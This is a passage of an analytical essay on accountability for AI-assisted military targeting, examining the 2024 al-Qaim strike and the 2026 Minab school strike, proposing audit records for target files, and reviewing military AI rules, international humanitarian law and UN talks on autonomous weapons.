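Investigators can rerun a model only if someone kept its inputs, and armies sometimes fail to keep much simpler facts. After an air strike in Iraq in 2024, the American military said it could not tell whether AI had helped choose the target. Years before American missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

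Both attacks targeted places or equipment, and nothing public suggests that a model scored any of the people who died. They still matter for someone like Idris, because an army that selects a person also relies on software and on data that may be old. The record missing from the al-Qaim case was about the software. At Minab, somebody knew that the data were wrong, but the people choosing targets never learned this.

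### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim near the Syrian border, hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother Anmar described the scene for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. Rescuers searched around the car with flashlights, and Anmar had to identify what they found.

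The United States later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to the family, but it did not explain how the strike happened. Anmar says the family received no payment from the American military.

In the month of the strikes, Schuyler Moore told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Moore was chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer vision is software that finds objects in images, and the software in this case was Project Maven's image-recognition models. Airwars treats her interview as the American military's first public statement that AI had helped identify the targets of particular strikes.

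The quoted words are less specific than that. They would fit either a program that had marked every rocket launcher in the region for weeks or one that had picked out a single car in al-Qaim that evening.

### "No indication" and "no way of knowing"

The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", and added that the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an expert said the second statement raised "every red flag I can think of".

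Airwars calls the statements an apparent contradiction, but both could be true if the investigators' file simply had no entry for software. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments. Officials write them mainly to decide whether civilians died, and have not so far used them to examine the technology behind a target. An inquiry of that kind would find no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it, so its finding is very weak evidence that nobody did. (The internal investigation may have gone further than a normal assessment. Central Command has not published it.)

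The second statement is harder to understand, because the military announced the strikes and must have had a list of what it hit. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that nobody could tell which of those targets Moore had in mind. Either way, the command had no record that would answer a yes-or-no question about its own strike.

A clear yes would not have explained al-Rawi's death. Maven might have correctly identified a launcher or a vehicle full of weapons that he happened to be standing beside. It might have mistaken an ordinary car for a military one. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts like those of western Iraq, so that possibility is worth checking. Or an officer might have chosen the target from video without Maven's help. American forces also blamed some of the damage on a second explosion after the strike, according to Airwars' casualty assessment.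 An investigator would need to know what the missile was aimed at before blaming a model.

Even connecting the death to the strike took some work. According to an earlier version of Airwars's assessment, the military admitted to two civilian deaths from that night but did not say whether they were in Iraq or Syria. By the time of the 2026 investigation, the accepted figure was one. Most local sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, though one listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade.

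Older American files show that outsiders can sometimes find the reason for a decision, and see that it was poor, because somebody wrote it down. On 11 May 2017 American forces struck a vehicle because of its speed, according to declassified documents that Airwars examined. Officials who watched the footage afterwards soon recognised the dead as children. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, an official told investigators that the driver had come under more suspicion because he loaded his car "carefully" and "gingerly", though he was running errands. These are poor reasons for killing anyone, and they fail in the same way as Idris's 41 handsets, because the observers never learned why the driver behaved as he did.

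The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's image recognition, has since made part of the al-Qaim problem easier to solve. Its director said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence. The disclosure would help only if it stayed with the information through to the strike file. An officer who copies coordinates from a labelled image into an unlabelled document removes the evidence that AI was involved, probably without noticing.

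### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation. It relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's own inquiry and on more than two dozen other people, all of them anonymous. Together with CNN's reporting, it gives this sequence:

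| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and new entrances separate the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst logs the changes in a system with no link to the main intelligence database | Bloomberg's sources |
| Before the strike | Officials ignore repeated warnings to check old intelligence again | Three sources who spoke to CNN |
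| Late February 2026 | The site goes into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and comes out as a recommended first-day target | Bloomberg's sources |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | Bloomberg's sources |

The use of outdated data is the best-supported part of this account. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Central Command's officers had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The same day, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a probable intelligence error. The newspapers may have shared some sources, but publicly available satellite images show that the site had changed long before the attack.

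Seven years before the missiles hit the site, an American government analyst noted that it had changed. The main database still classified it as military, and officers used that database to choose targets. This failure differs from relying on an old photograph because the government already had a record of the change. The published accounts do not explain whether the analyst could have corrected the entry, or tried to.

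CNN's sources added in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence. They said that senior officials disregarded the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

Bloomberg's sources give a slightly different account, saying that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information. That is odd if alerts were already on the screen. The platform CNN described may have been a separate program, or the people who saw the alerts may not have been the ones relying on Maven. Or so many files may have carried the same alert that nobody read it any more. A log of each warning and who dismissed it would show which of these happened.

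Old data are normal in targeting. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that initial data are "just the start" of checking a target. Some arithmetic shows why the later checks matter. If a share *r* of the sites on a list change their use each year, the share of entries still correct after *n* years is

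$$(1-r)^n$$

If 2 per cent of entries became wrong each year, a rate invented for illustration, 20 of 1,000 would be wrong after one year and 132 after seven. Better image recognition would not reduce this number, because even a model that identified every building in a seven-year-old picture correctly could lead to strikes on places that had since become something else.

Phone numbers probably change users more often than buildings change use. If 15 per cent of phone numbers got a new user each year, 28 per cent of those on a two-year-old list of fighters would belong to somebody else.

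American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the order for such a large attack had left less time for checking. But a military that records when each entry was last verified can check the oldest entries first. If 200 of the 1,000 sites had last been verified more than five years earlier, and comparing each with a new satellite image took half an hour, ten analysts could check all 200 in a ten-hour day.

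The people most likely to make such a comparison had mostly left. After Hegseth dismantled the civilian harm programme, Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. They said such reviews had been routine in recent years but never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have saved the school. Even a casual viewer of the 2018 image would probably have seen that children played there, so getting someone to look at the image would have been harder than interpreting it.

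### Maven's part in the selection

Bloomberg's sources said that Central Command staff entered the school's site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and that the site was among the recommendations for the first day. They also said that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff relied on its AI too much. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this, including AI's role in selecting the school.

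The database had classified the school as a military site for years, so even on the officials' account, the mistake did not start with AI. The word "recommended" could mean that Maven ranked the school above other targets, matched it with a weapon, or only displayed it on a map while people ranked the targets.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in that answer, just as officials have an interest in blaming a contractor. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data, though users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. One person familiar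 with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. It could not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the system that held the note.

### The death toll and the unpublished report

Sources disagree about how many people died:

| Who gives the figure | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| EFE, November 2026 | 120 | 156 |
| Drop Site News | 120 | At least 156 |
| Bloomberg | At least 123 | More than 150 |
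| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March 2026 | 150 | – |
| Iran's government spokeswoman | 168 | 182 |

The Spanish news agency EFE counts the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Drop Site's reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and arrived at the same numbers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The two counts may share a source, but they are more detailed than the others. Stewart and Ali report the ambassador's figure in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, but could not confirm it. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives an early total of 165.

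Babnet's *بزشكيان يحمّل واشنطن وتل أبيب مسؤولية مقتل 168 تلميذاً في ميناب* gives the Iranian government's death toll of 168 pupils and 14 staff. President Masoud Pezeshkian repeated the figure of 168 on 27 November, the day EFE reported 120.

In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to withhold it until after the congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

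The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 27 November. Admiral Cooper linked the explosion to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May, but ABC Color reports that Washington has not acknowledged responsibility. A father whose son died at the school told EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best satellites had attacked it.

A draft House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the investigation report to send it to the armed services committee. The 30 days would not start while officials called the investigation unfinished. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain in mid-November.

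Others have reached conclusions without the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The Pentagon's inspector general is leading a wider review of the war with counterparts at two other agencies, according to Brest's *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (2026).

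### What an audit record should contain

The gaps in these two cases suggest most of what an army should store. Al-Qaim shows the need for a number that links a target file, a strike and any later report of deaths. It also shows the need for a list of every program that contributed, with its version, or an entry of "none" if no program did. A blank entry leaves investigators with "no indication", which could mean that nobody used AI or that nobody recorded its use.

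The Minab strike shows that one date per source is not enough. A record needs separate dates for when the fact was observed, entered, and last checked. If the screen shows only the date of the last edit, a clerk who corrects the spelling of a town in 2025 can make an observation from 2013 look recent.

The record also needs an input snapshot, a copy of the data as they were when the model or analyst used them. Somebody has presumably corrected the school's classification since the strike, so an investigator who opened the database now might see the site listed as a school and not understand how anyone missed it.

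When a model scores the target, the army should add the score, the threshold, the error rates at that threshold, the name of the person who set the threshold, and a feature attribution with its method and reference group. The record should also show which warnings appeared, what the user did about them, who reviewed the file, how long it was open, which documents the reviewer read, and why they approved it.

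Idris's record might look like this, with invented dates and details:

| Entry | Idris's file |
|---|---|
| Target number | 0611-38, also used for the strike and any harm report |
| Sources | Phone records for 10 May to 8 June; list of fighters' numbers, last checked two years ago |
| Link between phone and person | Network registration from 2021; never checked |
| Input snapshot | Raw phone records and feature values: 41 handsets, 4 known numbers, 3 night journeys |
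| Model | Version 3.2, trained on 2 June, with a copy of its labels |
| Score and threshold | 74 against 70; a named major lowered the threshold from 90 on 7 June |
| Precision at this threshold | 29 per cent |
| Attribution | Handsets 31, known numbers 26, night journeys 12 |
| Reference group | A user with no points for any feature, who scores 5 |
| Warnings | "Fighters' numbers not checked for 24 months"; dismissed at 14:03 without a reason |
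| Reviewer and time | Analyst 118, 11 June, 14:02 to 14:05; did not open the raw records |
| Reason for approval | "Many handsets, known contacts" |
| Later steps | Commander approved a one-line summary on 11 June; strike on 20 June; no identity check in between |

An investigator could learn from this page that Idris would not have been on the list four days before the review, that nobody had confirmed he was the person using the phone, and that the commander never saw how close his score was to the threshold.

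The dismissed warning was important. If each of the four known numbers added the same 6.5 points to Idris's score, removing one would lower it to 67.5 and take him off the list. With 28 per cent of a two-year-old list out of date, the chance that at least one of four numbers had a new user is 1 − 0.72<sup>4</sup>, or about 73 per cent. All four of Idris's contacts were fighters, but the analyst could not have known that without checking.

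The snapshot would also let an investigator compare Idris with the other phone repairers in his town. If they score 58 on average, with 29 points for handsets, 20 for known numbers and 4 for night journeys, only 16 of his 74 points set him apart from them.

The weakest entry is the reason for approval, because the analyst only repeated the attribution in words. On a better form, the analyst would state which innocent explanation they had considered and what evidence from outside the model ruled it out. Analysts could fill this in with stock phrases, but an inspector could find those quickly by searching for identical answers. Software can store most of the other entries automatically. Writing for two minutes about each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 working hours.

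### Testing the record against the two strikes

| Entry | Al-Qaim | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target number | Would connect al-Rawi's death with one of the 85 targets | Adds little, since the strike is well known |
| Programs and versions | Would settle whether Maven had contributed | Would show whether Maven ranked the school or only displayed it |
| Dated sources | Would show which images the army used and when it took them | Would show how old the military classification was |
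| Input snapshot | Would let investigators run the image model again | Would preserve the classification that officers saw |
| Score, threshold, attribution | Useful only if a model scored the target | Could not show that the site had become a school |
| Warnings | No public report of any | Would show who dismissed them and why |
| Reviewer, time, reasons | Would show whether anyone had looked for bystanders | Would show whether anyone had looked at a recent image |

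In the al-Qaim case, the record would have helped by replacing the spokesperson's two statements with a single answer. But it could have protected al-Rawi only if somebody had used it to check the area before the strike.

An audit record would have a serious gap at Minab, because it stores the information that reached the file, and the analyst's note never did. An army could add a list of the databases its staff had searched, so that an investigator could at least see which ones they had missed. It would be better to let officers search every system at once by location. Anyone who entered the school's coordinates would then have found the 2019 note. Searching for a person is harder, because a note about Idris might be filed under an old phone number or another spelling of his name.

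The army could also check the dates before a strike instead of afterwards. Its software could block a file whose sources were too old until somebody attached a recent image or other new evidence. If CNN's sources are right, an alert that users can dismiss is not enough. A block would take time, and commanders in a hurry would want a way around it, so the record should include the name of anyone who overrides it.

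A school is one of the easier things to check because it stays in one place and satellites can photograph it. Stewart and Ali found that the school in Minab even had its own website. It would be harder for an army to check in 2026 whether Idris still used a number registered to him in 2021, because it would have to find someone who knew him or watch the phone long enough to see who answered it.

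## What military rules, courts and treaty talks require

No treaty specifically requires an army to keep a record like the one in Idris's file, or to find out why a model gave him 74 points. Several governments have promised in their own policies that people will understand the AI their forces use, and older rules about checking targets may require some of the same work. In September 2026, negotiators at the United Nations removed the words "explainable" and "traceable" from a draft text on weapons.

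### American rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its AI should be traceable. "Relevant personnel" need an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. The principle applies to all the Pentagon's AI, so it would cover a program like the one that scored Idris.

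An army could follow the principle by keeping good records of where the training labels came from and teaching its analysts how a random forest works, without anyone checking what produced Idris's score of 74. The records would help an investigator, but the principle gives no rights to Idris's family or anyone else outside the Pentagon.

Weapons fall under a stricter rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development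 and again before troops receive them.

The directive would apply to a homing missile fired at Idris's phone, but generally not to a separate program that only put him on a list. The missile's operator could understand every control without knowing why anyone had chosen the target. Since late 2023, Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators should at least learn if officials weaken it.

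Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. He ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so those contracts would set no limits on use beyond those in the law. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as its makers intend. He also set up a board that can waive internal requirements unless a statute imposes them. The 2020 principle is largely an internal requirement, as is much of Directive 3000.09, so the board could probably exempt a program from parts of them without asking anyone outside the Pentagon.

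### NATO, Britain and the 2023 declaration

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle does not specify who should understand them. The 2024 revision of the strategy kept its principles, and each member applies them to its own forces.

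Under a principle Britain's Ministry of Defence set in 2022, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in ways of achieving this. Idris's score is one such output. JSP 936, a directive of November 2024, gives detailed instructions for following the principle. The 2022 policy also accepts that some models are hard to explain fully, and requires the ministry to be able to audit either the system or its outputs. Checking a few hundred names, as Israeli staff reportedly did with Lavender, might count as an audit of outputs even if nobody could explain any of the scores.

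The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits and to resist automation bias. Their own defence personnel should be able to audit the systems' methods, data sources and documentation. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

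| Rule | Who should understand what | One decision or the system? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traceability principle (2020) | Relevant personnel: the technology, its development and its operation | System | The Pentagon |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators: the controls. Relevant personnel: the technology and data | Weapon system | The Pentagon; Congress must hear of changes |
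| US AI strategy (2026) | No additional duty to understand | Neither | The Pentagon |
| NATO principle (2021) | No named group: AI applications | System | Each member state |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant individuals: systems and their outputs | System, and arguably one output | The Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Users and approvers: capabilities and limits. Defence personnel: methods and data | System | Each state, for its own forces |

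Developers and investigators appear only under broad terms such as "relevant personnel", and the targeted person doesn't appear at all. Commanders are better covered because they approve the use of force, but training helps them only if they know a model was involved. According to The Washington Post's sources, Israeli intelligence reports did not include this information.

The weak point of these policies is the word "appropriate," which doesn't specify how much an analyst with three minutes to review a file must understand. Under that wording, an army could decide that knowing the error rate is enough, or it could require the analyst to see the handset records and ask about repair shops.

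### The military exclusion in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation. Someone whom a bank rejected because of an AI-generated credit score, for instance, could ask what part the system played in the decision. But Article 2(3) excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates it.

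The exclusion depends on how a system is used. The Act covers the use of a language model by banks and hospitals, but not an army's exclusively military use of the same model. If a police force later took over a military scoring program to deal with ordinary crime, the Act would cover that use.

The EU's legislators reasoned that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That law binds armies, but it has no equivalent of the bank customer's right to an explanation.

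### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer therefore has to know how the weapon will behave, and has no sound basis for approving it if nobody can predict whether it will hit fighters or civilians where an army plans to use it.

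A reviewer may not need to understand a model's reasons. Tests could show that a gun reliably distinguishes missiles from passenger aircraft, even if nobody can explain its neural network. But explanations would help show when the test results are likely to stop holding. For example, a model that recognises fighters by their recent changes of address might pass every test before an evacuation order, then fail the following week because civilians have moved too.

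A review can also become outdated when a model is retrained or its settings change. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, would have had states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 cut the precision of Idris's model from 71 to 29 per cent. If the model had been part of an autonomous weapon, the drop would have been a good reason for a new review, though an army might argue that changing a setting is not a modification.

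Nobody outside the state normally sees such a review. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. Ukraine's delegate told the expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures, while some parties to it have none. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye agreed to the group's text only on the understanding that each state's reviews follow its own obligations and that nobody is required to share source code or training data.

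### Precautions under Article 57

Article 57 comes closer to Idris's case because it applies to individual attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. They must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from attacking if they expect excessive harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Many of these duties are also customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the protocol.

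The rule does not mention explanations, but it can be read as implying a duty to understand why the model selected someone. If a model's score is an important part of the case against a man, an officer cannot verify the target without knowing what the score is based on. For a random forest, a laptop can calculate an attribution quickly, so it would be hard to call that infeasible. An attribution such as "41 handsets" gives the officer something specific to check.

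The other reading is that the law regulates what an attack does and leaves the choice of tools to the army. Armies have long relied on informers, dogs and radar without fully knowing how each reached its result. At the Geneva talks in 2026, Britain's delegate described Article 57 as requiring judgements about expected effects and military advantage. The ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not necessarily mean directly controlling the weapon. Singapore's delegate said the standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. All three statements are in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

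This second reading is convincing for a gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, which was also Singapore's example, but less so for a list of people. The ICRC spoke of controlling effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", and an average error rate does not describe any specific attack.

Yet an officer could verify Idris's case without understanding the model. An informer who said that Idris runs a repair shop would settle more than a perfect attribution could. So while Article 57 requires the army to check the person by whatever means are feasible, it probably contains no general duty to explain scores. An explanation becomes part of the duty to check when it is the practical way to find out what to check. If each review took an hour, ten analysts working ten-hour days would need about 14 days to review the 1,395 people the model flagged. If attributions showed that 60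 of those cases rested mainly on handset changes, one analyst could check them together for repair shops, which would be an easy precaution.

The argument is weaker in practice for a language model, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Reading that reasoning therefore cannot replace opening the documents. An officer who reviewed only the explanation might have verified less than one who ignored it and listened to the call.

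Enforcement is difficult under either reading. A state is responsible for its forces' violations and can discipline or prosecute its soldiers. Where it has jurisdiction, the International Criminal Court can try people for intentionally attacking civilians. But intent is much harder to prove against a commander who believed a wrong score than against one who knew the man was a phone repairer.

### Israel's 2006 ruling on targeted killing

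Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than most courts in describing what an army must know before it kills a particular person and what it must do afterwards. Human rights groups had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court held in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* in December 2006 that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The main opinion, by the court's recently retired president, Aharon Barak, applied customary law because Israel had not joined the protocol.

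Barak set four conditions for attacking a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities:

- The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof.
- It may not kill the person if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too great a risk to its soldiers.
- The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage.
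- After the attack, there must be a thorough, independent investigation of how accurately the army identified its target and of the circumstances. In appropriate cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians.

Idris's score would hardly meet the first condition. The army never checked who carried the phone, and the model had no data on what he did with it. Barak also gave examples of people who take only an indirect part, including someone who sells food or medicine to fighters or gives them general logistical support. A man who repairs fighters' phones seems closer to these examples than to someone who drives fighters to an attack, though the call records of both would include the numbers of known fighters.

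To meet the condition about a later investigation, an army needs the kind of audit record that would have helped at al-Qaim. An investigator judging how accurately the army identified someone must see what its officers knew at the time. Barak did not require a statistical explanation, and no army was publicly describing machine scoring of this kind in 2006. But if a score helped identify the target, an independent investigation that could not examine it would lack part of the evidence.

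If +972's sources are right about the 20-second reviews and the dropped checks after strikes, Israeli practice in the war that began in 2023 was very far from this. Israel could reply that Barak was discussing civilians, and that it treats the armed wing of Hamas as an organised armed group whose members it may attack at any time. That is a serious legal argument about confirmed fighters, but it doesn't justify attacking a civil defence worker wrongly listed as one, because the army still had to verify that he was a member.

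The demand for an investigation has had some effect, though slowly. In July 2002 Israel killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, with a one-ton bomb that also killed more than a dozen civilians. The government agreed to a special commission while petitions were before the Supreme Court. In 2011, more than eight years after the bombing, the commission found the harm to civilians disproportionate and blamed intelligence failures, but found no grounds to suspect a crime. In the United States, Kareem's lawsuit ended without any investigation of whether the government had tried to kill him.

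### How "explainability" left the UN text

The expert group that debated Article 57 belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 the group drafted "elements" that states could later turn into rules on lethal autonomous weapons. It worked by consensus, so any state could block a text. The wording on understanding these weapons changed repeatedly:

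| Draft | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| December 2025 | None of the four words; states should ensure, through tests and training, that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do |
| Start of September 2026 | Most or all of the words again, in a paragraph that states disputed |
| 3 September 2026 | A weapon that "can be understood", with the disputed terms apparently still there |
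| Final report | Use and anticipated effects that "can be understood", without the four words |

Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the rule on weapons review, counted the four words among the core elements of the early draft. After they were removed, some participants at an informal meeting asked to restore the language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The December draft still had useful provisions. It said states should provide understandable controls and take steps against automation bias, and it would have required them to have effective ways of investigating possible violations.

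When the terms returned, Mexico and Peru supported them, and Ukraine called the provisions on predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense". Others asked how predictable a weapon had to be, a question Singapore noted the United Arab Emirates kept raising. Australia suggested the wording "adequately" predictable and explainable, meaning enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair had earlier removed "adequate" because delegates found such terms ambiguous. Without a qualifier, though, a state could read "predictable" as a demand for certainty, which no weapon can meet.

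Britain's delegate made the most precise objection, saying that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, she defined traceability as the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, data lineage and "decision logic", and said the term generally does not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. She suggested referring simply to explainability. Britain wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide how to develop and use it.

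Her definition is narrower than the one needed to reconstruct a strike, because it leaves out the human approvals. It also shows why explainability is a poor substitute for data lineage. An accurate explanation of the model's output at Minab could still have failed to reveal that the military classification was years old, which data lineage would have shown. The gap at al-Qaim was also in the records.

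On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He told delegates that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the paragraph now required only that it can be understood. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some states did not accept the paragraph's terms as agreed language in the law of war, and said he had clarified what the concepts meant. The terms therefore seem to have still been in the draft a day and a half before the session ended.

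Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted after the final negotiations no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened widely supported provisions, but does not specify who demanded this cut. The negotiators also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

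If the United States did oppose the words, it would not necessarily be contradicting its own policies. A government can tell its officers to build explainable systems and still refuse to let other states treat explainability as a legal obligation. The American delegate told the group that his main concern was to separate existing legal principles from everything else. That is reasonable, but the group could have addressed it by writing "should" instead of deleting the terms.

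The remaining requirement, as the chair described it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". His description doesn't specify who must be able to understand them. An army could plausibly comply by giving its own commanders error rates for the desert, the city and the coast. It would not have to explain why the weapon attacked a particular person, or keep the data from the day of the attack.

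### The November 2026 mandate

In November 2026, the treaty's parties had to decide what to do with the text, and they gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The mandate is to develop an instrument on applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and a binding protocol is only one option, according to A News.

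Citing the conference president, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. These majorities did not decide the outcome because the conference also works by consensus.

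Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open. A News reported that the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start treaty negotiations immediately. Both assessments are fair. Many states had discussed these weapons for a decade without agreeing to write an instrument. They could now write one in 2028, but it might not oblige anyone to do anything new. Supporters of explainability could propose the deleted words again during those two years, but any state that objected in September could block them again.

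### Why Idris's program would stay outside

Even a binding protocol might not apply to the program that selected Idris. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The program sends a name to an analyst, but it has no weapon and does not engage the target itself.

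Under the September text, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who chooses the target. On the last day, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition covers a system that decides which targets to attack when people have set only the characteristics of potential targets. A system is excluded if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets.

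That would produce results like these for Idris:

| Arrangement | Would it count as an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|
| A drone finds and attacks anyone who scores above 70 | Yes |
| An analyst approves Idris after three minutes, and a missile homes in on his phone | No |
| An officer approves all 1,395 names with one click, and drones find and attack them | Unclear |

The person, the data and the score of 74 are the same in every row. The last row is unclear because the chair spoke of a group that personnel "have themselves determined", and gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. Clicking on a list that a model drew up looks rather different, but a government could argue that its officer determined the group by approving the list.

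There is a case for leaving decision support out of the treaty talks when a human chooses the target. The convention regulates weapons, while decision support includes maps, databases and translation software that armies use for many other purposes. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that once personnel have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". The person who makes that judgement must already comply with the principle of distinction and Article 57. A narrower scope also makes consensus easier, and states would probably resist any rule that exposed how their intelligence services choose targets.

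That argument works if approving a name involves a real judgement. Under it, the Lavender officer B. would count as having determined his targets, though he described himself as a "stamp of approval". An army could avoid rules on autonomous weapons by having someone like him approve every strike. Rules based on how much the reviewer knew and checked would prevent this, but they would have to cover the whole process of choosing targets, including the intelligence files that states are least willing to open.

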